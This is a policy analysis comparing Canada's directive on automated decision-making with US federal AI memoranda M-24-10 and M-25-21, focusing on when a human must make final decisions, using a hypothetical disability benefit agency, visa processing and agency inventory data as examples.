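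A rule that covered only fully automated decisions would let departments avoid it by adding a person who does nothing. A witness told another parliamentary committee that people often rubber-stamp an algorithm's decision and announce that a human decided, to evade regulation and human rights protections (openparliament.ca). In Canada, a department that did this would gain little at the first step, because it would still have to complete the impact assessment and meet the requirements of the resulting level.

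The exclusions depend on whether the software replaces judgment. The directive doesn't cover programs that calculate a payment from a published formula or apply a clear age limit from a regulation. At the benefit agency, it would probably exclude software that compares a recipient's income with a limit set in law, but it would cover the model that reads medical reports and predicts whether someone still qualifies.

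The directive applies to small trials if they affect real clients. The guide treats a pilot as production when its outputs contribute to decisions about some clients. If the benefit agency tries a Level III model on 200 recipients, a caseworker must make the final decision on all 200. The directive would not apply if the agency instead ran the model on old files whose outcomes are already settled.

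### Visas: a system that approves and officers who refuse

The final decision can be hard to identify when a process has several steps, as in immigration. The Government of Canada lists eligibility and admissibility for entry as examples of administrative decisions. The directive also covers software that sorts applications by complexity using machine-defined criteria, but not software that sorts them by simple legal criteria such as age. The Open Government Portal includes an assessment of tools that help process applications for privately sponsored refugees, so the immigration department has used automation well beyond tourist visas.

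The best-known system processes visitor visa applications. The immigration department began testing it in 2018 on online applications from China and India, and in 2022 extended it to applications from outside Canada more generally. By the department's account, the system sorts applications by complexity. For routine applications, it can approve the applicant's *eligibility*, which includes having enough money and being likely to leave at the end of the visit. An officer then decides *admissibility*, which concerns security, criminal history and health, and makes the final decision on the visa. An officer assesses both eligibility and admissibility for all other applications. The department maintains that the system never refuses an application or recommends refusal.

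Only an officer can refuse a visa, so this arrangement protects applicants from the error that would hurt them most, a wrongful refusal by the system. It also saves officers' time on the applications least likely to need their review. If the system wrongly approves someone's eligibility, the applicant loses nothing, but the government may admit a visitor it would have refused.

It is less clear whether the arrangement would satisfy the Level III rule. An officer makes the last decision on every application, which meets the requirement on a literal reading. But in routine cases, the officer decides only admissibility and takes eligibility as settled, so the system makes one of the two decisions on which the visa depends, and nobody reconsiders it. The proposed wording would require people to review the system's decisions for accuracy and appropriateness, so at Level III an officer would presumably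 have to look at eligibility too. Neither the current nor the proposed wording would require this at Level II.

Even when only officers can refuse applications, the system influences refusals because it determines which applicants skip a full eligibility assessment. Two people with similar finances and travel plans could be treated differently because one comes from a group that the model classifies as routine. An officer might conscientiously apply the law and refuse the other, and the officer's notes would not show that the first applicant never faced the same questions. Correcting this disparity would require monitoring outcomes across groups, because an officer who reviews only the refused applicant's file can't detect it.

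The directive, not immigration legislation, limits automation in this field. The Immigration and Refugee Protection Act expressly allows the minister to use an automated system to make decisions. A future government could therefore relax the requirement that a human make the final decision on visas by amending an internal instruction, without Parliament changing the Act.

### What the Federal Court asks

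Applicants have also asked the courts who really decided their cases. In *Haghshenas v Canada* (2023 FC 464), an applicant from Iran challenged the refusal of a work permit, partly because the officer had used Chinook, a tool the immigration department built on spreadsheet software. Chinook displays information from many applications together and helps officers draft their notes.

The Federal Court found that a visa officer, not the software, had made the decision, although it accepted that artificial intelligence had assembled some of the input. The judge considered whether the decision was reasonable on the record, regardless of whether anyone had used artificial intelligence to reach it. The court dismissed the challenge, even though the judge's description of the tool was more favourable to the applicant than the department's. The department has always maintained that Chinook contains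 no artificial intelligence.

This approach follows from the court's role on judicial review, which is normally to decide whether the decision-maker's reasons justify the outcome, given the facts and the law. The court doesn't usually investigate how much thought the official gave the case. It can set a decision aside if an officer adopts a poor recommendation and gives poor reasons. But when an officer adopts a recommendation without thinking, the applicant will struggle to show that anything went wrong if the reasons on file are adequate.

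The ruling is therefore weak support for a department trying to show that it has met the Level III rule, because the court considered reasonableness and fairness, not what Appendix C requires. An officer can be the legal decision-maker and still do too little to satisfy the directive. An officer might also study a file carefully, comply with every row of the appendix and still reach an unreasonable decision.

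An applicant may have a better chance challenging an error in the reasons than challenging the tool. Mach (2026), in *Adjudicator relied on ‘phantom’ citation to remove refugee status*, reports a Federal Court ruling on an adjudicator who had relied on a "phantom" citation in removing a man's refugee status. The judge found that the error undermined the decision. An applicant making this kind of argument needs to show that the cited authority does not exist or does not support the decision, but does not need to show how it got into the reasons.

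The proposed duties on explanations and overrides could help applicants who complain about the tool. In a case like *Haghshenas*, a record of what the system displayed, what the officer did with it and how often officers depart from the system's output would be far better evidence than general claims about software. But the directive gives applicants no direct remedy if the department fails to keep these records.

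### The benefit agency at Level II and Level III

The benefit agency's model could be rated Level III or, with enough mitigation points, Level II, and the two ratings lead to very different processes.

At Level II, the agency may let the model decide all 10,000 renewals. It must tell recipients in plain language that it uses an automated system, explain each refusal, and have at least one expert review the system. A results page published by Public Services and Procurement Canada similarly lists a duty to explain refusals directly below permission to decide without direct human involvement.

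Suppose the model wrongly refuses a recipient on 20 March. The payment stops in April. In early June, a member of the quality assurance team finds the error in a sample and overrides the decision. The recipient has gone two months without the benefit, and the agency has complied with the 2023 text and, on this point, with the proposal. If the file had not been in the sample, the recipient would have had to rely on an appeal.

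At Level III, this could happen only if a caseworker had also made the mistake. The deputy head must approve the system, staff must complete their training, and a caseworker must make the final decision on each renewal. The agency still has to choose how to organise the work, and the next table shows how the rule applies to six possible arrangements.

| Arrangement | Does a human make the final decision? |
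|---|---|
| The model sends refusals at once, and caseworkers check a sample each month | No. The check comes after the decisions have taken effect. |
| Letters go out after 48 hours unless a caseworker stops them | No. If the caseworker does nothing, the model's output becomes the decision. |
| The model renews clear cases, and caseworkers decide the others | Not for the renewals, which are decisions too. |
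| A caseworker approves 200 recommendations with one click, without opening the files | Doubtful under the 2023 text. No under the proposal, because nobody has reviewed them for accuracy and appropriateness. |
| The model decides whether the recipient is still disabled, and a caseworker checks the income and signs | Only if the caseworker can examine and reject the medical finding. |
| A caseworker reads the file and the recommendation, then decides | Yes. |

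The third arrangement resembles the visa system, and the agency would probably prefer it. Suppose the model recommends 8,500 renewals and 1,500 refusals. Caseworkers would need 750 hours to decide only the refusals, compared with 5,000 to decide all the files. The Level III rule therefore adds 4,250 hours of casework a year on files where the recipient would have received the benefit anyway.

Some of that time is useful, because a caseworker may notice that a recipient should receive a higher rate, or that a mistaken renewal would create a debt the agency would later try to recover. But the harm from a wrongful refusal is usually much greater and more immediate. Appendix C's rule on explanations reflects this difference by applying to denials, but its row on human involvement does not. Requiring a human to make the final decision on every refusal, at Level II as well as Level III, would arguably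 protect recipients better than the present rule and take fewer hours than Level III does now.

One way the agency can save time under the existing rule is to renew some awards using criteria that the law defines and that need no judgment. If regulations provided that an award for a listed permanent condition continues while income stays below a fixed limit, software could check the condition and the income without the directive applying. Caseworkers would then decide only the files that need the model.

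The agency could also ask for an exception. A department that can't meet a requirement may apply to the Government of Canada's Enterprise Architecture Review Board once the responsible assistant deputy minister and the department's chief information officer have approved the request. According to the scope guide, the department must identify the requirement and explain why it can't comply. The guide doesn't rule out exceptions to the requirement that a human make the final decision. An agency whose caseworkers could decide refusals but not routine renewals would at least have a specific case to put to the board.

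## How US agencies decide that a use of AI is high-impact

A US federal agency classifies each use of AI as either high-impact or not, rather than scoring its systems. For high-impact uses only, M-25-21 requires the agency to test the AI, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, arrange human oversight and offer a way to appeal.

M-25-21, the April 2025 memorandum, still appears to be in force without amendment. In early December 2026, the Social Security Administration's web page on AI, *Super intelligence at Social Security*, still cited it as the basis for the agency's strategy and compliance plan. Other parts of the government have issued their own policies on how to apply the memorandum, and some of these narrow its scope.

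### From the definition to a written determination

The Office of Management and Budget defines high-impact AI as AI whose output serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect. An official can apply the definition in four steps:

1. Check that the memorandum covers the software. It covers models that learn from data, however simple, but not programs that only follow rules people wrote.
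2. Decide whether the output is a principal basis for something the agency decides or does.
3. Decide whether the effect is serious enough and falls on a protected interest. These interests are civil rights and privacy, access to programs such as housing or employment, access to critical government services, health and safety, critical infrastructure, and strategic assets.
4. Check the use against OMB's list of purposes presumed to be high-impact. An official who thinks a listed use is not high-impact must explain why in writing.

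Simple models matter in practice. Friedler and Selbst give the example of the Department of Veterans Affairs, which uses logistic regression, a statistical method much older than the current interest in AI, to calculate a risk score for its patients.

The list has 15 categories, including patient diagnosis, crime forecasts, risk assessments of asylum seekers, screening of job applicants and decisions on whether someone remains eligible for a benefit. A use outside the list can still be high-impact if it meets the definition.

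OMB applies the presumption only to AI that "serves as a principal basis" for a decision in one of these categories, which makes it weaker than it looks. An official must first decide whether the AI's output is a principal basis, and that is the hardest question. Read literally, the presumption establishes only that the decision's effect is serious, and an official who thinks the output is not a principal basis could argue that no written explanation is necessary. A footnote in the memorandum confirms that AI can be part of a process in a listed category without being high-impact.

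In the 2025 inventory, agencies marked 110 AI uses as presumed high-impact but not actually high-impact. Valerie Wirtschafter, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, said many agencies justified this by saying that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. She considers the definition "extremely narrow".

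The official who writes the determination sends it to the agency's Chief AI Officer, who doesn't have to approve it but can reverse it at any time. The agency must publish a summary, and OMB can ask for the full document. Nobody outside the agency has to read it before the AI goes into use.

### What changed from the 2024 memorandum

M-24-10, the March 2024 memorandum, had two categories of AI. Safety-impacting AI could significantly affect human life, the climate and environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. Rights-impacting AI could significantly affect a person's civil rights, privacy, equal opportunities or access to services. M-25-21 merged the two categories, and Friedler and Selbst conclude that it covers largely the same range of AI.

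OMB no longer presumes that AI for protecting elections and voting infrastructure is high-impact. It also removed many uses in education from its lists of presumed high-impact uses, such as detecting cheating, influencing admissions and monitoring students online. The new definition still mentions access to education, so an admissions model could be high-impact, but an official no longer has to rebut a presumption to decide that it isn't. The definition doesn't mention the climate or the environment.

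The wording of the threshold probably matters more. The 2024 definitions already contained the phrase "principal basis", but the lists applied to AI that would "control or significantly influence" an outcome. A score can significantly influence a decision without being a principal basis for it. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of the uses that agencies had flagged in 2024, 175 (85 per cent) were still high-impact in 2025. Agencies downgraded 32, more than half of them because of the principal-basis test. The downgraded uses included some that triage threats at FBI field offices. Eight uses that agencies had not flagged in 2024 became high-impact in 2025.

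### Human review and the principal-basis test

OMB states that a use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision. An agency therefore can't avoid the duties just by having a caseworker sign each letter. A signature doesn't take a Canadian system out of the directive's scope either. But human review can affect how much the decision depends on the AI's output. If a caseworker studies the evidence and reaches a conclusion independently, the model's recommendation may have little effect on the decision.

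In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, advised agencies that AI used to evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact, although OMB's list includes pre-employment screening, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). OPM reasoned that the AI's output is generally not a principal basis for the decision if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the logic and then adopts the result. In OPM's view, the official's own review has to justify the decision, and the mere presence of a human is not enough.

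That is a fair reading of M-25-21 if the official could have justified the decision without the AI, but it is much less convincing if the official starts from the AI's summary and recommendation and looks for a reason to disagree. OMB's phrase is "*a* principal basis", so a decision can have several, and the AI's output can still be one of them after an official reviews it. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed the clearer instructions but told FedScoop that summaries and recommendations about applicants would probably strongly influence who gets hired.

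Under OPM's reading, an agency can cite careful human review as the reason a use is not high-impact, but M-25-21 then no longer requires it to train the reviewers or monitor the results. If caseworkers later start approving recommendations without reading the files, the output becomes a principal basis for the decisions, and the agency may not notice. An agency that relies on human review this way should at least record how long caseworkers spend on each file and how often they disagree with the model, and reconsider its determination when those figures change.

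### Classifying the disability benefit model

Suppose the benefit agency is a US federal agency and wants the model to decide renewals without a caseworker. The model was trained on past renewals, so the memorandum covers it. The use is clearly high-impact because the model's output is the only basis for each decision, a refusal stops someone's income, and OMB's list includes decisions on continued eligibility for benefits. Good records or privacy safeguards would not change that, whereas in Canada enough mitigation points could move the same model from Level III to Level II.

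The answer is less clear if the model recommends an outcome and a caseworker decides. Under OPM's approach, the agency could reasonably argue that the use is not high-impact if caseworkers still spent half an hour on each file and read the medical reports before they saw the recommendation. But then the model would save hardly any time. If the agency allowed five minutes per file, the work would fall from 5,000 hours a year to about 833. Most caseworkers would then have to rely heavily on the recommendation, so the agency should treat the use as high-impact.

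**The model only sorts files by urgency.** The Social Security Administration has used a model to identify disability applications that staff can handle sooner. According to its inventory (Social Security Administration, 2024), the Quick Disability Determinations process screens new applications for those that are very likely to succeed and have medical evidence readily available. Such a model does not directly influence whether a particular person qualifies.

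At the benefit agency, a model that sorts files would probably not be high-impact if payments continued until a caseworker decided each file. If awards expired while files waited, the order of the queue would determine who lost a month's income. The model's output would then be a principal basis for an *action* with a material effect, even though a caseworker made every decision on eligibility. The Office of Management and Budget warns of this kind of risk from AI that performs a background task or silently fails to act. The agency could avoid most of the problem by continuing payments during the wait.

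**An officer reads the score among ten other documents.** Here the test becomes very hard to apply. The number of documents says little about their weight, because an officer might skim ten medical letters and remember the one page with a number on it. The agency could measure the score's influence by hiding it on a random half of the files that the model scores as likely refusals. Let $r_s$ be the share of these files that officers refuse when they see the score, and $r_h$ the share they refuse when they don't. The influence of the score is then roughly

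$$w = r_s - r_h$$

If officers refuse 140 of 200 files with the score and 60 of 200 without it, $w$ is 40 percentage points, and it would be hard to deny that the score is a principal basis. If they refuse 68 with it and 60 without it, the difference is four points and could easily be due to chance. M-25-21 does not require such an experiment or specify how large the difference must be.

Even if the score has a small effect on average, it might make no difference to most files but decide the borderline ones. It would then be a principal basis for some refusals but not for others. OMB's categories apply to a use of AI, not to individual files, so the agency would have to choose one answer for all 10,000 recipients.

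Friedler told FedScoop that it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. That test would settle the case of the ten documents. It would also subject tools with a minor role, such as a search function that finds the latest medical report, to the full set of duties. Canada can use a broad test because the duties at Level I are light. The US has a single set of duties, so whether a use counts as high-impact matters much more there.

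### Pilots and waivers

A high-impact use can be exempt from some or all of the duties. A pilot is exempt if its scale and duration are limited and the Chief AI Officer certifies it. The agency must still let people who interact with the AI opt in and out "when possible" and apply the usual practices "where practicable".

These conditions give agencies a lot of discretion. In a trial on 200 recipients, the US benefit agency could let the model decide every renewal, while its Canadian counterpart would need a caseworker to decide each one at Level III. OMB sets no maximum size or length for a trial. A three-month trial on 200 volunteers clearly qualifies, but an agency might argue that a two-year trial covering a whole region does too.

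A waiver removes one or more of the required practices from a specific use. The Chief AI Officer must first assess the risks of that system in its context and conclude in writing that compliance would either

- increase risks to safety or rights overall, or
- create an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations.

Suppose the benefit agency already relies on the model and then discovers that nobody has completed the independent review. If switching off the model would leave 3,000 recipients without payments, the officer might reasonably waive the review for a few months. The expense of the review would be a weaker reason for a waiver. The officer can't delegate the decision, must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and must certify each year that it is still valid. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) also requires agencies to publish a summary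 and justification of each waiver. If an agency keeps the use out of its public inventory, it must still publish how many requirements it has waived.

The Department of Homeland Security has gone further. FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026) reports that a directive in effect since September 2026 lets the department's Chief AI Officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including its bans on certain uses. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected that the directive provides for no independent review, public notice or expiry date. Waivers must be consistent with government-wide policy, so formally the officer can't use them to set aside M-25-21. The officer can still waive the department's own prohibitions, such as the one on improper large-scale surveillance.

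### How many uses agencies call high-impact

The 2025 inventory lists 3,611 uses of AI, and agencies classified 445 of them as high-impact. In 2024 they flagged fewer, 351, as rights- or safety-impacting, but according to Brookings the share fell from 16.5 per cent in 2024 to 12.3 per cent in 2025. The inventory includes projects in development, pilots and retired systems, but excludes the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies.

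Estimates of the overall growth differ. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives an increase of 105 per cent from 1,757 uses in 2024, while Brookings gives 69 per cent, apparently because it started from a later and fuller count. Some of the growth comes from better reporting. NASA went from 18 uses to 425 mainly because it began to include research projects. Reported uses were already rising before the current memorandum. *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, found that they rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024 at 11 agencies.

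The share of AI uses rated high-impact varies widely between agencies. The counts below come from *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an unofficial register built from OMB's data file.

| Agency | High-impact uses | All reported uses | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 215 | 367 | 59% |
| Justice | 114 | 314 | 36% |
| Social Security Administration | 9 | 33 | 27% |
| Homeland Security | 55 | 238 | 23% |
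| Energy | 29 | 340 | 9% |
| Health and Human Services | 2 | 447 | 0.4% |

Agencies' different missions explain part of this. A hospital system like that of Veterans Affairs uses AI in diagnosis, while a research laboratory may use it only on experimental data. But a health department with 447 uses found only two that were high-impact, which is surprising. Differences in how agencies apply the principal-basis test probably explain some of the gap. FedScoop reported in 2025 that agencies' compliance plans also varied in the number of steps for classifying a use.

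### What happened at the April 2026 deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that their high-impact uses met the required practices. An agency must stop using any AI that doesn't comply. The rule applies to the AI function, not the whole service, so the benefit agency could switch off the model and return the files to its caseworkers.

Under the 2024 memorandum, agencies that needed more time to comply could get an extension of up to a year. MeriTalk's *Feds Double AI Use Cases in 2024 to 1700* reports that 206 of the 227 rights- or safety-impacting uses in the first count received one. OMB considered why the agency was late, how it would manage the risks in the meantime and whether switching off the AI would interrupt a critical service, according to the government's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference*. M-25-21 has no procedure for extensions, so an agency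 that wasn't ready in April 2026 had to obtain a waiver, stop using the AI or show that the use wasn't high-impact.

For FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done to comply, and some did not reply. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that did not comply. Veterans Affairs reported on the safeguards for its 90 deployed high-impact uses and moved four others back to development or retired them. NASA said its one high-impact use had the proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review.

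Other agencies reclassified systems as not high-impact. The Environmental Protection Agency did this for a records management system, and the Department of Energy did it for two Copilot tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. These decisions may well be correct, since a general office assistant is rarely a principal basis for a decision about someone's rights. But reclassifying a system is also the easiest way to meet a deadline, and outsiders can't judge whether the change was justified without a detailed explanation.

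FedScoop found very few waivers. The Department of Energy had waived the independent review for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, though it had classified the tool as not high-impact and so didn't need a waiver. Five departments had neither updated their inventories nor answered FedScoop's questions. Two of them, Justice and Homeland Security, account for 169 of the 445 high-impact uses.

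The published data on safeguards are very incomplete. In mid-April 2026, Brookings found that more than 85 per cent of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information. In the data behind *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, agencies reported an established appeal process for 16 of the 445 high-impact uses and a fail-safe for 37, and left about 71 per cent of the answers on each safeguard blank. The figures for the 445 uses overstate the problem, because OMB required these answers only for fully deployed uses, and many of the 445 were still in development or on trial. A blank doesn't prove that a safeguard is missing, but it means that a benefit recipient who looked up a deployed model often couldn't find out whether the agency had met its duties or should have switched the model off.

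## What US rules require a human to do, and when

Neither OMB memorandum sets a general rule that a human must make the final decision above a given level of impact. Both require human oversight of AI that significantly affects people, but they let the agency choose whether a person acts before a decision takes effect, afterwards, or only when somebody appeals. M-24-10 did require agencies to identify which decisions the AI could not make alone, but M-25-21 does not.

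### What the 2024 memorandum required

For every rights-impacting or safety-impacting use, the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to identify any decisions or actions in which the AI was "not permitted to act without additional human oversight, intervention, and accountability". An agency had to split each use into separate decisions and determine whether the AI could make each one alone. The benefit agency's model, for example, might renew a payment, refuse to renew it, change the rate or request a new medical report. The agency could let it renew payments and request reports, but require a caseworker for refusals and rate changes.

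OMB gave no test for choosing these decisions, and the word "any" allowed an agency to conclude there were none. The sentence also didn't explicitly require a person to make the decisions the agency identified. "Not permitted to act without" suggests that oversight had to be in place when the AI acted, so a monthly check of letters already sent probably wouldn't have been enough. But an agency could have argued that it complied by sending refusals automatically after 48 hours unless a caseworker stopped them, an arrangement that fails the Canadian rule at Level III.

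When a person could not practicably step in immediately, the AI needed "an appropriate fail-safe that minimizes the risk of significant harm". OMB's example is a safety mechanism that must act immediately to prevent harm, where waiting for someone's approval would defeat the purpose. The example is about speed, not the cost of staff, so it fits benefit renewals poorly, since a refusal letter can wait until a caseworker is free.

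Agencies also had to notify affected people when rights-impacting AI resulted in an adverse decision. If someone wanted to contest the decision, the agency had to provide "timely human consideration and potential remedy, if appropriate", but only where this was practicable and consistent with the law and government-wide guidance. An agency that could not offer an appeal had to create some other form of human oversight.

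Agencies also had to let people "conveniently opt-out from the AI functionality in favor of a human alternative", again where practicable. They did not have to offer this if they used the AI solely to deal with fraud, cybersecurity incidents or criminal investigations. The Chief AI Officer could waive the requirement if the human alternative would be less fair or the opt-out would cause the agency undue hardship.

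An opt-out, unlike an appeal, can bring in a caseworker before a payment stops. But recipients must opt out before they know what the model will decide. Suppose the model would refuse 1,500 of the 10,000 renewals, and one recipient in ten opts out, regardless of whether the model would refuse them. A caseworker would then decide 150 of those 1,500 cases, and the model would refuse the other 1,350 without anyone reading the file.

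These duties had little time to take effect. Agencies had to comply by 1 December 2024, but most of the uses in the first count received extensions, and OMB rescinded the memorandum on 3 April 2025. As a result, there is little evidence about which decisions agencies would have reserved for people.

### What the 2025 memorandum kept, loosened and removed

| Practice | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) | Change |
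|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight of decisions | Agencies identify decisions the AI may not make without additional human oversight | Oversight must be "suitable for high-impact use cases" | Loosened |
| Fail-safe | Required where a person can't practicably step in at once | Required for all high-impact uses, but only "when practicable and consistent with existing agency practices" | Broader but weaker |
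| Operator training | Periodic and specific to the system, and must address automation bias | Periodic and specific to the system | Mostly kept |
| Human review on appeal | For rights-impacting AI, "where practicable" and "if appropriate" | For all high-impact AI, "when appropriate" | Kept and extended |
| Other oversight if no appeal is possible | Required for rights-impacting AI | Not required | Removed |
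| Opt-out | Required for rights-impacting AI where practicable, with exceptions | Only in pilots, "when possible" | Removed outside pilots |
| Notice of an adverse decision | Required for rights-impacting AI | Not required | Removed |
| Periodic human review of the system | At least once a year and after significant changes | Periodic, "where feasible" | Loosened |

In 2025, the Office of Management and Budget changed the fail-safe provision by moving the word "practicable". The 2024 version required an agency to have a fail-safe if a person could not practicably step in. The 2025 version requires a fail-safe only if the fail-safe itself is practicable. An agency can now have no fail-safe and no one available to step in, provided that a fail-safe is impracticable and the agency can still call its oversight suitable.

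The reference to "existing agency practices" weakens the provision further. An obvious fail-safe would be for the benefit agency to continue each payment until a caseworker has read the file. But the agency could argue that this is inconsistent with its existing practice of stopping payment after a refusal, even though that practice causes much of the harm.

"Suitable" is vague, but it still has some meaning. Agencies must document how they have implemented the minimum practices, so a reviewer can ask why this form of oversight suits this use. An agency would struggle to answer without working out which of the model's decisions could do serious harm. A careful agency will probably still make the list that M-24-10 required, but a reviewer can no longer insist on seeing it.

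The appeal provision in M-25-21 is qualified, but it still promises people affected by AI-enabled decisions "a timely human review and a chance to appeal any negative impacts", and it covers safety as well as rights. The review comes only after the decision has affected them. OMB doesn't define "timely". It lets agencies use their existing appeals, however slow those are, but warns them against placing unnecessary burdens on the person appealing.

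### The nearest either memorandum comes to a human final decision

Neither memorandum makes an exception for the most serious uses. M-25-21 applies the same human oversight provision to a model that informs parole decisions and to one that controls access to a government building. Both uses are on OMB's list of purposes presumed to be high-impact, but being on the list doesn't determine what a person must do in an individual case.

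The opt-out in M-24-10 was probably the closest either memorandum came to requiring a human decision. It could give someone a human decision before anything took effect, but only at that person's request and subject to the exceptions. M-25-21 has a weaker version for pilots. Both memoranda also list as a risk factor the use of AI where people reasonably expect a human to be primarily responsible for the decision. Disability benefits fit that description well, but neither memorandum requires an agency to meet the expectation.

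The clearest human decision that M-25-21 requires at a fixed time is approval of the whole system. Before an agency deploys high-impact AI, it must complete an impact assessment, and the official who accepts the risk must sign it, so one signature could cover all 10,000 renewals.

### The AI Bill of Rights and the argument for continuity

Much of M-24-10's language on human involvement comes from the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a white paper that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy released in October 2022. One of the Blueprint's five principles was "human alternatives, consideration, and fallback". A year later, President Biden ordered OMB to set minimum practices for government AI, drawing on the Blueprint where appropriate. His order specifically mentioned human consideration of adverse decisions. Friedler and Selbst trace the connection in detail. Friedler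 co-wrote the Blueprint, so she knows its history first-hand but has an interest in its legacy.

OMB copied the Blueprint almost word for word in places. The Blueprint called for timely human consideration through a "fallback and escalation system" if an automated system failed, produced an error or affected someone who wanted to contest the result. M-24-10 used the same phrase but kept only the last of these conditions, so that provision did not require an agency to involve a person when nobody contested an error.

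The Blueprint also called for human consideration before any high-risk decision in sensitive fields such as health and criminal justice. This provision was not binding, but it is much closer to Canada's rule than anything in the memoranda. The nearest equivalent in M-24-10 required agencies to identify decisions that the AI could not make alone, which left each agency to judge which decisions were risky enough to need a human.

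Friedler and Selbst argue that the continuity between the two memoranda is more notable than the changes. Both define AI in the same way, impose minimum practices on uses with serious effects and prohibit uses that don't comply. This is partly because both administrations had to follow the same statutes, and neither rescinded the executive order on government AI from President Trump's first term. Friedler and Selbst also think the government needs such a document whoever is president. They call the memoranda "intermediate instruments", which turn broad principles into instructions that very different agencies can follow. OMB's single technical office could not supervise thousands of uses, from detecting invasive bullfrogs to assessing veterans' risk of suicide, so OMB prescribes procedures and defers to agencies on the details.

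This helps explain why OMB lets agencies choose when human review happens, but it doesn't show that OMB had to. Canada's directive also covers very different departments, yet it fixes the timing at Levels III and IV. Friedler and Selbst treat the Canadian questionnaire as another intermediate instrument, but call the required sign-off its "only solid barrier to deployment". That underestimates the Canadian rules, because a Level III system may not make final decisions even after the deputy head approves it.

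Their argument is also more convincing about the memoranda's general structure than about human involvement. They acknowledge that removing notice and the opt-out is a shift away from individual rights. They also warn against reading too much into every cut, since M-25-21 has about 9,700 words and its predecessor had 14,700. The drafters may have cut the duty to identify decisions because they thought "suitable" oversight implied it. The drafters can't have cut the opt-out for that reason, because nothing else in M-25-21 gives people outside a pilot the same choice.

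Langevin (2026) is more critical of the 2025 version in *Who Governs Government AI?*, an analysis for the Federation of American Scientists. Langevin argues that the 2025 version replaces protection before harm occurs with remedies afterward, and that agencies will apply it unevenly because they differ so much in staff and expertise. For instance, the Department of Homeland Security had its own framework for determining which systems are high-risk, while the small Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency was still developing its procedures.

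The concern about uneven protection is well founded, but the problem is older than M-25-21. Langevin cites a 2023 study in which researchers could verify fewer than 40 per cent of the actions required under earlier federal AI policies. The criticism of remedies is only partly right, because M-25-21 keeps human review on appeal and extends it to more kinds of AI. Comparing the memoranda, Langevin also concludes that human oversight "remains", but overlooks the loss of the duty to identify decisions. For someone whose benefit depends on a model, losing that duty may matter more than the changes to appeals.

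### How agencies have chosen the moment

Some agencies have made their own rules about what AI may not decide. According to CDO Magazine, a January 2025 Department of Homeland Security directive prohibits staff from relying on AI output as the sole basis for an arrest, a fine or the denial of government benefits. Staff therefore need some other basis before a denial takes effect, but not before an approval does.

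This rule depends on the outcome, not on an impact score, so an officer can tell immediately whether it applies. Its weakness is the word "sole", because an officer who checks an applicant's date of birth and then adopts the AI's recommendation could claim to have relied on more than the AI. The rule is also easy to suspend, because the department's Chief AI Officer can now waive such prohibitions.

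The department describes a stricter practice for immigration. According to the law firm BMD, it says that human officers keep the authority to decide, and that AI doesn't independently grant or deny immigration benefits. If so, US officers decide both approvals and refusals, whereas Canada's visa system can approve an applicant's eligibility in routine cases. But the department could change this practice more easily than a rule.

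The Department of Veterans Affairs has made a similar commitment on disability claims. GovCIO Media's *VA Uses Automation, AI to Process Record Benefits Claims* quotes an official who told lawmakers that automation "will not make any decisions and will not deny a claim". The software gathers information for the people who decide. Nextgov/FCW's *VA is increasingly looking to AI to enhance claims processing* (2026) describes one such tool, which fills in parts of a draft memo on a veteran's exposure to toxic chemicals. Completing the memo by hand can take 30 to 60 minutes.

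The department has not applied this principle to all its benefits. One of its automated systems made decisions on payments to the families of veterans who had died. Task & Purpose (2026) reports that the system mistakenly approved $22,692 for one family in two days, and that its wrongful approvals came to at least $2.7 million in a year. *VA Disability Benefits* (Thomas, 2026), testimony to Congress by GAO's chief scientist, reports that the department's inspector general found legal or procedural problems in almost all the automated decisions and letters. The VA Office of Inspector General recommended that quality reviews give these decisions the same scrutiny as traditionally processed claims, and it recorded the recommendation as implemented in July 2026.

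OMB's rules would probably not have prevented these errors. WHQR (2026), a public radio station, reports that the inspector general blamed flaws in the system's predefined rules, and neither memorandum covers purely rule-based software. Canada's directive isn't limited to AI, so it might well have applied to a system that decided whether military service had caused a death.

The Department of Veterans Affairs may also give AI a larger role in disability claims. In its strategy, *Building the Future* (2025), the department expects AI to become capable of "preliminary adjudication", but it doesn't explain what a person would do afterwards. It also plans to identify and change policies that limit automation. Those could include a commitment that people decide every disability claim, and M-25-21 would not stop the department from dropping it.

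### The benefit agency in the US and Canada

Suppose the benefit agency is a US agency that wants the model to send all 10,000 letters, while caseworkers check 200 files a month and handle appeals. M-24-10 would have required the agency to decide whether the model could refuse people without additional oversight, offer an opt-out where practicable, and tell refused recipients about the AI. M-25-21 only requires it to show that its oversight is suitable, train its staff, provide a fail-safe where practicable, and offer human review when appropriate.

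The plan is difficult to defend even under M-25-21, because a four-month appeal without payment is hardly "timely" for someone with no other income. The agency could solve this by deciding appeals within two weeks, by paying recipients until their appeals end, or by having a caseworker decide every refusal. Any of these could satisfy the memorandum, although they involve a person at different times.

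The table compares the minimum requirements with Canada's.

| Question | Canada, Level II | Canada, Level III | US, M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May the model refuse a renewal alone? | Yes | No | Yes, if the agency's other oversight is suitable |
| May the model renew a payment alone? | Yes | No | Yes, on the same condition |
| Who chooses the moment of human review? | The department | The Treasury Board, which requires a human final decision | The agency |
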